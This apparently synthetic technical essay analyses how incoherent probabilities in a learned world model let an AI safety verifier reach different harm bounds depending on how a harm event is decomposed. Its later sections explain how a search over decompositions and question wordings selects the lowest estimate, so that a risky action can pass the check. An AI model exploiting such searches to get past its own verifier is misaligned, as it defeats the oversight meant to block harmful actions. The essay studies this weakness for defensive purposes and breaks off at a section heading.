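# Harm bounds that depend on how an event is decomposed when a world model's probabilities are incoherent

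## World models, verifiers and coherent probabilities

A harm bound is an upper limit on the probability that an AI system's action will cause harm. Several proposals for safer AI require such a bound before the system can act. A checking program calculates how likely an action is to cause harm and blocks it if the probability is too high. This calculation needs a model of the world, which has to be learned from data where the world is too complicated for engineers to describe by hand. A learned model may give its probabilities one question at a time, and nothing guarantees that they are consistent with each other. When they aren't, the calculated probability of harm depends on which questions the checking program used.

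### The three parts of a guaranteed-safe design

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave this family of proposals its name and common structure in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They object that people who try to make a system misbehave may find failures, but finding none doesn't show how likely failure is. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to meet the stricter standard applied to aircraft and nuclear plants, with a number for how likely failure is and a supporting argument that others can audit.

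Three components produce the number. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, and it has to answer queries about the consequences of a proposed output. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that uses both to certify that the system meets the specification. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the road, the weather and the other drivers, and the specification might be a ranked rulebook for driving.

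Verifiers are graded from Level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to Level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). Level 9, the most relevant here, is a sound bound, which means the true probability of failure is never higher than the verifier's figure. "True" here means true relative to the world model, so if the model is wrong about the world, the bound can be wrong too. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system with a proof of safety over those steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand per step over a hundred steps, this lower bound is roughly 90 percent. But this calculation still assumes that the proof is about one model with one set of probabilities.

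Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, simplify the design by treating harm as a yes-or-no event, H. The verifier rejects an action if the upper bound on the probability of H is above an acceptable level. Their world model is a posterior, obtained by putting prior weights on competing theories of the world and using Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the theories that predicted the data better. Each theory gives H a probability, and so does their weighted average. An exact posterior is a single probability distribution, no matter how much uncertainty it expresses.

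### A predictor that answers one query at a time

Exact posteriors over rich theories of the world are computationally infeasible, so they have to be approximated. A prominent attempt is Scientist AI, from the AI safety non-profit LawZero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its central component, the Predictor, which takes two statements, x and y, in ordinary language, mathematics or code, and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability of y given x. One sample statement is "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". To use the Predictor as a safety check, the surrounding software queries it for the probability of a particular harm given a candidate action, and withholds the output if that risk exceeds the risk of abstaining by more than a set margin. The estimate can come directly from a neural network, or from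 an average over intermediate statements that another learned component, the Explainer, proposes.

Mathematically, the Predictor is a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each query on a very long list. It is stateless, meaning that the number depends on the current query and not on any record of earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues count this as a safety feature, since a scheme that requires many queries is harder to carry out without memory. The drawback is that the Predictor cannot take its earlier answers into account.

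### Four rules for combining probabilities

A verifier can query the world model for the probability of H itself, and the reply is called the direct answer. It can also split H into other events, which is called a decomposition, then query the model for their probabilities and combine the replies using four elementary rules. For example, suppose an AI controller at a chemical plant proposes to open a valve, and the harm is an overflowing tank. A sensor should close the valve in time, unless it is stuck.

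- The complement rule: P(not A) = 1 − P(A). If the sensor is stuck with probability 0.1, it works with probability 0.9.
- The chain rule: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). If a stuck sensor leads to an overflow with probability 0.3, then "stuck sensor and overflow" has probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.
- Marginalization, or the law of total probability: P(B) is the sum of P(z) × P(B | z) over a set of cases z, exactly one of which must hold. If the tank overflows with probability 0.01 even when the sensor works, the overall probability of an overflow is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.039.
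- The union bound: P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B). If a pipe bursts with probability 0.02, the probability of an overflow or a burst is at most 0.039 + 0.02 = 0.059.

Safety engineers like the union bound because it holds whether or not the two accidents tend to happen together. For any single distribution, it can overstate the risk but never understates it.

These rules cannot conflict when applied to a single probability distribution, because each is a theorem about all distributions. They also allow some probabilities to be calculated from others. Because the chain rule works in either order, the figures above imply that the probability that the sensor was stuck, given that the tank overflowed, must be 0.03 / 0.039, or about 0.77.

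That makes the rules useful as tests. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) applies two of them to models that assign labels to cases described in ordinary language. The probability of a broad category should equal the sum of the probabilities of the fine labels inside it, and the probability of a fine label should equal the probability of its category times the probability of the label given that category. A model can pick the correct label both when it assigns the label directly and when it chooses the category first, yet give that label very different probabilities. This may not matter to someone who only wants the label, but it matters to a verifier, which compares the probability itself with a threshold.

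### Coherence and the Dutch book

A set of probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution could produce all of them. In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave a betting test for coherence. Each probability is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and an opponent can buy or sell tickets at those prices. A Dutch book is a set of trades that guarantees the opponent a profit. De Finetti proved that, for a finite collection of events, the probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists.

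Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example they describe as particularly incoherent, taken from a language model's forecasts of a stock's return. They measured the return in units of its recent standard deviation and asked about each range of values in a separate session. The model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two small ranges make up the large one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833.

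An opponent buys a ticket on each small range, for 0.7833 in all, and sells a ticket on the large range for 0.8167. The opponent keeps the difference of 0.0334 wherever the return lands. If it lands between −1 and 1, one of the two small tickets pays the opponent 1, which covers the 1 the opponent owes on the large ticket. If it lands anywhere else, no ticket pays.

Spread over the three tickets, the profit is about 0.0111 per unit staked. The largest profit per unit staked that an opponent can guarantee equals the smallest change that would make the answers coherent, where the size of a change is the most that any single answer moves. Here, raising the probabilities of both small ranges by about 0.0111 and lowering that of the large range by the same amount makes the two small ranges add up to the large one. Adding events to the list never reduces this measure. Coherence is therefore always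 relative to a particular list of events, and a model may be coherent on twelve questions but incoherent once a thirteenth is added.

Philosophers have long argued over whether a person who is open to a Dutch book is thereby irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that the person can decline to bet, and that taking the other side of a set of bets that guarantees a loss guarantees a gain. The dispute doesn't matter for a verifier, because nobody will bet against it and the theorem serves only to test whether any distribution fits the numbers. A remark by Frank Ramsey, who first stated the argument, briefly, in 1926, is more relevant. The encyclopedia quotes his observation that people whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on how their options were worded, which he thought absurd. Similarly, a verifier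 with an incoherent world model can reach different harm bounds for the same event depending on how the event is decomposed.

### Incoherent is not the same as inaccurate

A model's probabilities can be coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution fits them all, without being accurate about the world. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by precisis 150 percent. The forecast is ridiculous but coherent, because a probability distribution can put all its weight on that one outcome. Probabilities can also be close to accurate but incoherent. Suppose the correct probabilities for two small, non-overlapping ranges and their union are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.80, and a model answers 0.41, 0.40 and 0.80. No answer is off by more than one percentage point, but no distribution fits all three, because the model's probabilities for the two ranges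 add up to 0.81.

Incoherence does show that some of a model's probabilities are wrong, even when the correct ones are unknown. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, compares language models' direct answers with figures calculated from their other answers, on problems where the correct probability is known exactly, and scores coherence and accuracy separately. If the direct answer and the calculated figure disagree, at least one of them must be off by at least half the gap. Agreement doesn't show that either is accurate, because both may be the same wrong number.

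### Why separate answers need not agree

A language model can assign incoherent probabilities to events even though it is, mathematically, a probability distribution, because that distribution is over texts. Wagner and Abend (2025) help to clarify this in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*. The model gives every possible next token (a word or word fragment in its vocabulary) a probability given the tokens so far, and multiplying these by the chain rule gives a probability for the whole string. The resulting distribution over strings is coherent by construction.

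Many different strings can describe the event of a coin landing on heads, including "The coin landed on heads". Adding up the probabilities of all the continuations of a prompt that mean "heads", and doing the same for "tails", gives a proper distribution over the outcomes, but that distribution reflects how people write as well as how coins fall. Wagner and Abend cite the finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

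The alternative is to ask the model to state a probability. The reply, say "0.6", is a string that the model generates as a continuation of the prompt, not a marginal probability calculated by summing over other strings. Suppose a model replies "0.6" with near certainty when asked whether it will rain tomorrow, and does the same when asked whether it will stay dry. Its distribution over strings is still valid, but the two stated probabilities sum to 1.2, which violates the complement rule. The chain rule for tokens does not prevent this, because it does not constrain how the numbers in replies to different prompts relate to each other. Even within a single reply, Wagner and Abend note, nothing forces a list of stated probabilities to sum to 1.

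The Scientist AI Predictor learns differently from a chatbot, and its training objective penalizes inconsistent answers. It aims at a posterior that is one joint distribution over all the statements, but Bengio and colleagues write that in practice it "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution" over them. They also describe the network's quick direct answers as potentially incoherent.

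Suppose a network is asked for the probabilities of A, B, and "A or B", where A and B can't both happen. The possible answers are all the triples of numbers between 0 and 1, which fill a cube. The coherent triples are those where the answer for "A or B" equals the sum of the answers for A and B, and they form a flat sheet with no volume inside the cube. Training can move the network's answers towards the sheet, but there is no reason for them to land exactly on it unless the constraint is built into the network. A real list of queries has vastly more than one such constraint.

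Coherence is even harder to achieve because, in the strict sense, it requires a probability of 1 for every logical truth, including those that nobody has recognized as such. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who isn't fully confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because they haven't heard about the proof. That person is incoherent but not obviously unreasonable. The Predictor takes queries about mathematics and code, where checking whether one statement follows from others can take a great deal of computation, so Bengio and colleagues don't assume that it will identify every statement that follows from its data.

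### What a verifier can bound

If the world model is a probability distribution P, the model's probability of harm is a single number, P(H). Different decompositions of the harm event H are different ways to compute or bound that number. A proposed upper bound is correct if it is at least P(H) and wrong otherwise, even if the verifier cannot compute P(H) exactly.

If a list of incoherent answers replaces P, there is no longer a single probability of harm. As Potash points out, a predictor that violates the law of total probability gives answers that depend on how the question is broken up, so the direct answer can differ from the figures that various decompositions give. If the harm event in Andrews and Sarkar's example were a stock return between −1 and 1, and the threshold were 0.80, the direct answer of 0.8167 would block the action, but the sum of the two parts, 0.7833, would allow it.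 Both figures come from the same model on the same day, and there is no better reason to treat one of them as the model's probability of harm than the other.

Incoherence is different from uncertainty about which world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to be a set of models, in which case harm has a range of probabilities and the verifier can check the highest. If a model's answers are incoherent, no probability distribution fits them all. The set of distributions to check is then empty, and any bound on the probability of harm, whether one half or one in a billion, holds for every member of an empty set.

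## One harm, several bounds: a worked example

A fictional gas company stores fuel at three sites that share one alarm system. An AI controller proposes to raise the pressure in the tanks for a single shift, and a verifier must allow or block the proposal. The harm event H is "a leak occurs (A) and the alarm fails (B)", and the threshold for its probability is 1 percent. All the predictor's answers assume that the pressure goes up.

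### Five figures for one event

The verifier can query the predictor directly for the probability of H. It can also calculate that probability with the chain rule, starting from either the leak or the alarm failure. Since either the night shift or the day shift will do the work, it can average over the two shifts. It can also add up the probabilities of a leak with a failed alarm at each site.

| Route | The predictor's answers | Figure for H | Verdict |
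|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | H: 0.015 | 0.015 | Block |
| Chain rule, leak first | A: 0.10; B given A: 0.08 | 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.008 | Allow |
| Chain rule, alarm first | B: 0.04; A given B: 0.50 | 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.020 | Block |
| Marginalization over shifts | Night: 0.3; day: 0.7; H given night: 0.03; H given day: 0.004 | 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.004 = 0.0118 | Block |
| Union bound over sites | H at each site: 0.002, 0.003, 0.001 | 0.006 | Allow |

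With a coherent world model, the top four figures would be equal and the union bound could not be below them. Here the four range from 0.008 to 0.020, and the union bound is below all of them. Two routes allow the action and three block it.

No single answer looks wrong, but together the answers are incoherent. Alarms might well fail more often during leaks, perhaps because the gas damages the wiring, and the predictor puts the probability of alarm failure at 0.04 overall and 0.08 given a leak. A failed alarm might also be a sign of a leak, and the predictor puts the probability of a leak at 0.10 overall and 0.50 given a failed alarm. So a leak doubles the probability of alarm failure, while an alarm failure multiplies the probability of a leak by five. In any probability distribution these two factors are equal, because both are P(leak and failure) / (P(leak) × P(failure)).

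The answers are also quite close to coherent. If each one may move by up to δ, the leak-first figure can rise to (0.10 + δ)(0.08 + δ) and the alarm-first figure can fall to (0.04 − δ)(0.50 − δ). These meet at about 0.0113 when δ is 1/60. The other answers need smaller changes to fit the same total, so all twelve can be made coherent by moving each by at most 1.7 percentage points. Errors this small are enough to change whether the pressure goes up.

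### When the lowest bound is legitimate

Bounds can differ even when the model is coherent. Suppose a single distribution gives H a probability of 0.008. H requires an alarm failure, so the probability of an alarm failure, say 0.04, is an upper bound on the probability of H. Adding up the probabilities for the individual tanks might give a bound of 0.012, and adding up those for the sites might give 0.009. All three bounds are valid for the same probability, so the lowest is valid too. The verifier can therefore try any number of valid upper bounds and keep the lowest.

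A real example of a valid but loose bound comes from computer security. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies a pipeline in which a language model first sorts network traffic into broad categories, such as normal traffic or a denial-of-service attack, and then identifies the variant of the attack. Each stage outputs a set of candidate labels, using a cutoff that limits how often the set misses the correct label. If each stage misses at most 5 percent of the time, the union bound limits the probability of at least one miss to 10 percent. Across twelve combinations of models and datasets, the pipeline failed 7.3 percent of the time on average.

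Part of the gap arises because the union bound counts cases twice when both stages fail, and on one of the two datasets the stages tended to fail on the same traffic. Li found almost the same correlation when different models ran the two stages, which suggests that some traffic is simply hard to classify. One of the twelve combinations failed 10.6 percent of the time, slightly more than the bound. Li attributes this to calibration noise, since the guarantee holds on average over calibration samples, not for each one.

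For longer pipelines, Li gives a tighter bound. The stages are points joined into a single network by lines that form no loops. The bound is the sum of the stages' failure probabilities minus, for each line, the probability that the two stages it connects both fail. If three stages each fail with probability 0.05, and the three pairs fail together with probabilities 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005, the three ways to draw the lines give bounds of 0.12, 0.125 and 0.135.

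Li proves that the verifier may look at the data before choosing among these drawings, provided the confidence limits hold simultaneously for every stage and every pair. The bounds from all the drawings then hold simultaneously, including the lowest.

This permission covers only figures that are upper bounds. Li shows that subtracting all three overlaps produces a lower bound, so the 0.115 it gives in the example doesn't qualify. If three stages always fail together, with probability p, the formula gives 3p − 3p = 0. Li also advises operators to report the lower of the union bound and an estimate based on the measured correlation between stages, but that minimum can fall below the true risk if the sample overstates the correlation.

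A valid bound is often loose because it must hold for every distribution compatible with the known probabilities. Li constructs two distributions in which each of three stages fails half the time and each pair fails together with probability 0.27. The probability of at least one failure is 0.73 in one distribution and 0.96 in the other. Subtracting two of the pairwise overlaps from the sum of the stage probabilities gives a bound of 1.5 − 0.54 = 0.96, which holds for both distributions but is loose for the first.

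The gas company's verifier has no single distribution that matches both sets of answers. Any distribution that matches the leak-first answers gives H a probability of 0.008, and any that matches the alarm-first answers gives it 0.020. The argument for taking the lowest bound relies on every figure being an upper bound on the same P(H), which doesn't exist here. The lowest figure comes from the answers most favourable to the action, and a search over decompositions can find it even if nobody intends to cheat.

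Taking the highest figure is more cautious, but it isn't a guaranteed bound either, because all five routes may understate the risk or the verifier may have missed a sixth route with a higher figure. A verifier could instead use linear programming to find the worst distribution close enough to all the answers.

The simplest upper bound on an event's probability is the probability of a broader event, but even this bound can fail when a model is incoherent. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) examines vision models that choose among options and can give the merged option "A or B" a lower probability than A alone. If a verifier used such a model's probability for "A or B" as an upper bound on A, the bound could be lower than the probability the model gives A.

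Software can avoid this by querying A and B separately and adding the answers, but only if it can identify what the merged option contains. The options in the paper's test set list their members word for word, so a parser can split them. A parser can't split options such as "left half" or "a leak occurs", because they don't list their members.

### How errors in the answers spread

A verifier might accept that the predictor is slightly incoherent and add a margin. Suppose some coherent distribution lies within a slack δ of every answer. The combined figure's error relative to that distribution then depends on the rule used to combine the answers and on how many answers are combined.

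- A chain of k factors is off by at most kδ. For two factors, with answers q₁ and q₂ and correct values p₁ and p₂, the error is q₁q₂ − p₁p₂ = (q₁ − p₁)q₂ + p₁(q₂ − p₂). Each term is at most δ in size, because probabilities never exceed 1. A longer chain works the same way, one factor at a time.
- Marginalization over K latent states, meaning cases such as "night" and "day" that the verifier doesn't observe, is off by about Kδ. Errors in the conditional probabilities add at most δ in total, since their weights sum to 1. Errors in the K weights add at most Kδ, so the exact limit is (K + 1)δ. If the predictor's weights also sum to 1, overstating one means understating another, and the limit falls to (K/2 + 1)δ.
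- A union of n parts is off by at most nδ, because the errors simply add up.

These limits are for the worst case, and the real error in a chain is much smaller when its factors are small. With a slack of 0.01, the general limit on the leak-first route's error is 0.02, but its figure can rise by only 0.0019, from 0.008 to 0.11 × 0.09 = 0.0099, so the action still passes. The same slack can raise the shift route's figure from 0.0118 to about 0.022 and the site route's from 0.006 to 0.036.

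But the predictor's own answers rule out a slack of 0.01. With that slack, the probability of harm is at most 0.0099 by the leak-first route and at least 0.03 × 0.49 = 0.0147 by the alarm-first route, so no distribution satisfies both. A distribution fits the answers only if the slack is at least 0.0167, and at that level the leak-first figure can reach 0.0113, which is over the threshold. With that much slack or more, none of the five routes allows the action.

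Fine decompositions need very accurate answers. The bound from a union of n parts is never below nδ, even if every answer is zero. With fifty parts and a threshold of 1 percent, the slack δ must be below 0.0002.

The worst case assumes that all the errors push the figure the same way, but independent errors partly cancel. If fifty answers have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.0002, the error in their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.0014, which is 0.0002 times the square root of fifty. Decision analysts have studied this effect in people's judgments. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a formula for the random error in a decomposed estimate from the properties of its components, and sets out when decomposition should reduce error compared with a direct judgment.

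Decomposition did help in the experiments of *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, in which graduate business students judged 32 general-knowledge questions. Judgments built from conditional probabilities were more accurate than direct ones, and more stable when the students repeated the questionnaire. This is a good reason to decompose a hard question, but it doesn't justify comparing several decompositions and keeping the lowest estimate, because that favours whichever one has errors that happen to lower the result.

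### Rare harms and small denominators

A one-point error hardly matters for a probability of 50 percent, but it can turn 0.5 percent into 1.5 percent. Relative error, or the change in the odds, p / (1 − p), is therefore a more useful measure for rare harms. Potash measures residuals in log-odds for this reason. On that scale, a move from 1 to 2 percent is about as large as one from 33 to 50 percent, and the gap between the leak-first figure of 0.008 and the alarm-first figure of 0.020 is about as large as the gap between 39 and 61 percent.

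Relative errors also spread differently. Suppose that the correct probability is never more than 1.25 times the answer. A sum of answers is too low by at most the same factor, however many parts it has. A product of k answers can be too low by a factor of 1.25ᵏ, so the correct value for the leak-first route could be as high as 0.008 × 1.25² = 0.0125. A guarantee on relative error would therefore be much more useful to a verifier that relies on union bounds. But it is hard to meet, because an answer of 0 is acceptable only if the event is impossible.

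Dividing by a small probability can enlarge an error far more than adding or multiplying probabilities would. A verifier may have to calculate the probability of harm given an action from the probability of the action and the joint probability of the action and the harm. If these are 0.001 and 0.000008, the result is 0.008. If the joint probability should have been 0.00001 higher, the correct result is 0.018, because dividing by 0.001 multiplies the error by a thousand.

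In *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, Chan and Darwiche (2011) found this kind of magnification in belief networks. A belief network represents one joint distribution as a graph, with a table of probabilities for each variable given the variables that directly influence it. In their example, someone reports that people are leaving a building, but there is no sign of smoke. Given this evidence, the network assigns a probability of 0.50 to somebody having tampered with the fire alarm and 0.03 to a fire. Raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 increases the probability of tampering given the evidence from 0.50 to 0.65. So does lowering the probability of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047.

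Changing an input by 0.016 changed the answer by 0.15, about nine times as much. This happened because the calculation divides by the probability of a report without smoke, which is only about 0.022 according to the network's tables. Chan and Darwiche prove that the odds of an answer can never change by a larger factor than the odds of the input, and in this case both rise by a factor of a little over 1.8. They find no such general limit for absolute or relative changes in the probability itself.

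Their theorem concerns a change to one input of a network that remains coherent. A verifier can't apply it directly to a list of separate answers, because the answers may not fit any network. The theorem does suggest that an absolute slack, such as one percentage point, is the wrong kind of guarantee for rare events.

### Rounding can hide the whole risk

Suppose that H can happen in fifty mutually exclusive ways, each with probability 0.0008. The total probability is 0.04, four times the threshold. If the predictor rounds to whole percentages, it returns 0 for all fifty queries, and the verifier's sum is 0.

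The underlying distribution may be coherent. The same predictor would assign H a probability of 0.04 if queried directly. If the verifier put the fifty ways into five groups of ten, each group's probability of 0.008 would round up to 0.01, for a total of 0.05. So the figure is 0, 0.04 or 0.05, depending only on how finely the verifier divides the event.

Every part is small enough to round down, so these errors don't cancel as independent errors would. The general limit, nδ, still covers them. Rounding to whole percentages can move an answer by up to 0.005, so nδ is 0.25 for fifty parts, and a verifier that added this margin would block the action. Rounding every answer up would also be safe, but the total would then be 0.50. Both methods turn an understated risk into a greatly overstated one. The verifier needs more decimal places, and the extra digits have to carry information about the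 risk.

### Fault trees and human judgment

Psychologists found a similar dependence in people long before anyone asked language models these questions. Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that break a failure down into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, drew several versions of a tree for "a car fails to start" and tested whether people's estimates changed with the version.

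The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch accounted for. Some saw a pruned tree with three of the named branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

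In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report that the 93 people who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 percent of failures to "other", and 39 percent to the starting system, the ignition and mischief combined. When these three branches were missing, "other" should have risen to 46.8 percent, but the 29 people who saw that tree put it at 14 percent. Most of the missing share went to the remaining branches, and the battery's share rose from 26.4 to 43.2 percent. Another 26 people saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. They attributed 22.7 percent to "other", although the first group's answers implied 61.1 percent.

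The instructions required each person's estimates to sum to 100, so checking the sum on one tree would not have revealed the conflict. It appears only when we compare two trees, as with the gas company's leak-first and alarm-first answers. The result shows that the average estimate depended on how the tree was drawn, but since different people saw different trees, it doesn't prove that any one person was incoherent.

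Professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, made the same mistake, putting "other" at 21.5 percent on a pruned tree when the full tree implied 44.1 percent. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people, although the mechanics moved about 40 percent of the missing share to "other", while the lay group with the same tree moved only about 16 percent. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

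Why people behave this way is less clear. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: missing causes are hard to think of, the categories are ambiguous, and people don't find the pruned tree's cover story credible. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) describes a more general tendency for people's probabilities to lean towards an equal share for each listed event.

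Even a slight lean toward an equal split among the listed outcomes would matter for a rare harm. Suppose someone's estimate is 90 percent their considered judgment and 10 percent an equal split, and their considered judgment of the harm is 0.01. If the list has two entries, "harm" and "no harm", the estimate is 0.059. If it has ten entries and harm is one of them, the estimate is 0.019. Such a lean would also help explain another of the 1978 results, that people judged a branch more important when it appeared as two separate branches. Adding detail to the tree without splitting branches had only small effects.

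*Beyond Calibration* (2026) found a related pattern in some AI models. It used cases where exactly one of three labels applies, and compared the probability a model gave to "X or Y" with the sum of its separate probabilities for X and Y. The probability of "X or Y" was lower than the sum, by 0.137 on average for a decision model called Jev and by 0.041 for the language model Qwen3.8-27B. The paper relates its results to support theory, a psychological theory in which people judge descriptions of events, so an event seems more likely when its parts are spelled out. For a verifier, this incoherence makes a union bound higher than the direct answer, which is the safer direction. Missing branches and rounding to zero make the bound lower.

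In a second experiment, Fischhoff and colleagues replicated their result and measured how likely people thought a starting failure was from any cause, which is closer to a harm bound. People who saw a pruned tree judged a starting failure less likely than those who saw the full tree.

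## How a search for proofs or plans selects the lowest bound

The gas company's verifier had five ways to calculate one figure, but software that searches for a way to approve an action could try thousands. Because the search keeps the low figures and discards the rest, it no longer helps that the predictor overstates a risk about as often as it understates it.

### The lowest of many figures

Suppose an action carries a 3 percent risk of harm, the threshold is 1 percent, and a search can estimate the risk through m different decompositions. Each estimate's log-odds equal the correct log-odds plus an error. Assume the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A single estimate is then as likely to be too high as too low, but the lowest of ten is too low by about 1.5σ in log-odds on average, the lowest of a hundred by about 2.5σ, and the lowest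 of a thousand by about 3.2σ.

A plausible value for σ is 0.35, the size of the persistent incoherence that Potash found in Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model from Anthropic. One such error would turn a 3 percent risk into 2.1 or 4.2 percent, and the verifier would block the action either way. But a search that selects the lowest of a thousand such estimates would lower the risk estimate much further. The log-odds of 3 percent are −3.48, subtracting 3.24 × 0.35 gives −4.61, and converting back gives 0.98 percent.

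| Decompositions tried | Average error of the lowest figure | What a 3 percent risk looks like | Chance that some figure is below 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.0 percent | 0.07 percent |
| 10 | −1.5σ | 1.8 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 100 | −2.5σ | 1.3 percent | 7 percent |
| 1,000 | −3.2σ | 0.98 percent | 50 percent |
| 10,000 | −3.9σ | 0.8 percent | 99.9 percent |

The result depends heavily on σ. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Potash estimates σ at 0.08. With that value, the lowest of a thousand figures would be 2.3 percent, so the verifier would block the action. Both values of σ are borrowed for illustration. They describe the gap between a direct answer and a decomposition on questions whose correct probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and errors on rare harms may be larger or smaller.

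A search may also choose the wording of each question. Haiku's answers varied with wording by a further 0.64 log-odds. If that variation counts as error too, the combined standard deviation is 0.73, and the lowest of a thousand estimates of a 3 percent risk is about 0.3 percent. A verifier can reduce the error from wording by averaging over several wordings, but a search that picks the most favourable wording increases it.

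Under the normal assumption, the error grows slowly with the number of decompositions searched. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites the classical result that the highest of N standard normal draws averages at most √(2 ln N). By symmetry, the same limit applies to how far the lowest draw falls below zero on average. Doubling this limit requires raising N to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. A search would therefore be fairly unlikely to make a large risk look small. With σ at 0.35, only one decomposition in several hundred billion would put a 10 percent risk below 1 percent.

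Real errors may be less regular. Potash found that DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exactly coherent on most questions and consistently far off on a few. Suppose one decomposition in 500 misses the harm altogether. A search through a thousand independent decompositions then has an 86 percent chance of finding at least one of these, whether the risk is 3 percent or 30 percent.

### The optimizer's curse

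Decision analysts met this problem when comparing investments. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if no estimate is biased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that also works for risks.

Let a be the action with the lowest estimated risk and b the action with the lowest true risk. The estimate for a is no higher than the estimate for b, and the true risk of a is no lower than that of b. So the error for a, meaning its estimated risk minus its true risk, is at most the error for b. The error for b averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and b doesn't depend on them, so the error for a averages zero or less. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent.

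The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ more. With three equally good options, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. This shortfall drops to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart. These figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), after an error in the original simulation had made the curse look much weaker for options that differ.

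Selecting the lowest estimate is most misleading when all the options have the same true value. This is always the case for different decompositions of one harm event, because they have the same correct probability. A search over them can only find one whose error happens to make the estimate lower, whereas a search over actions also finds some that really are safer.

Correlation between the errors usually weakens the optimizer's curse. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options have equal value, and the analyst is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each one by a fixed amount. Applied to two equal risks, the lower estimate is too low 75 percent of the time if the errors are independent. If the errors are always the same, it is too low half the time, and choosing it adds no bias. If they are always opposite, it is always too low.

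Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model correlation by giving each candidate a shared error and an individual error. Selection inflates only the individual error. If any two figures' errors have correlation ρ, the understatement shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). In the example with σ at 0.35, the lowest of a thousand figures rises from 0.98 percent to 1.4 percent at a correlation of 0.5, and to 2.1 percent at 0.9. The shared error remains, so if the predictor overlooks a hazard on every route, all the figures are too low even before the search begins.

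Errors can also be mostly in one direction for a particular kind of split. In the three-label cases of *Beyond Calibration*, Jev's probabilities for the separate labels added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1, while Qwen3.8-27B's added up to 0.71. With a model like Qwen, a search could learn that asking about the cases one at a time tends to give a low total, and then do so every time instead of making thousands of attempts.

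### How quickly the choices multiply

An event can easily have more than a thousand decompositions. Suppose a disaster requires ten conditions to hold together, including a leak, a failed alarm and wind blowing towards the houses. We can apply the chain rule to them in any order, and n conditions have n! orders, which is 120 for five conditions, 5,040 for seven and 3,628,800 for ten.

All 3.6 million orders use the same 5,120 conditional probabilities, one for each condition given each possible subset of the other nine, so their errors are correlated. But the overlap also makes a low figure easier to find. The search can query the model for the probability of each of the ten conditions, choose the condition with the lowest probability, then query each remaining condition given those already chosen. Repeating this until no conditions are left takes 55 queries in total.

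The understatement is easiest to calculate if the ten conditions are interchangeable, because the correct answers at each step are then equal and the search selects purely on error. At the first step it keeps the lowest of ten answers, then the lowest of nine, and so on. The average errors that Smith and Winkler list for these cases add up to 10.7 times the standard deviation of a single answer on a logarithmic scale. If a complete chain of ten answers has a standard deviation of 0.35, each answer has one of 0.11, and the final figure is too low by about 1.2 on that scale. A 3 percent risk then comes out at 0.9 percent. A search that makes 55 queries therefore understates the risk slightly more than taking the lowest of a thousand independent decompositions does.

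Marginalization gives a search even more decompositions to choose from. The gas company averaged over the night and day shifts, but it could have averaged over the weather, the operator's experience, the age of the valves, or any combination of these. Ten candidate variables give 1,023 possible sets to average over, and twenty give about a million. The number of candidates has no natural limit, because any statement about the world can serve as a latent variable. In the Scientist AI design, a learned component, the Explainer, chooses the latent statements. It can also propose a structure over them, such as a chain or a graph, which determines how their joint probability splits into factors.

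### A proof search

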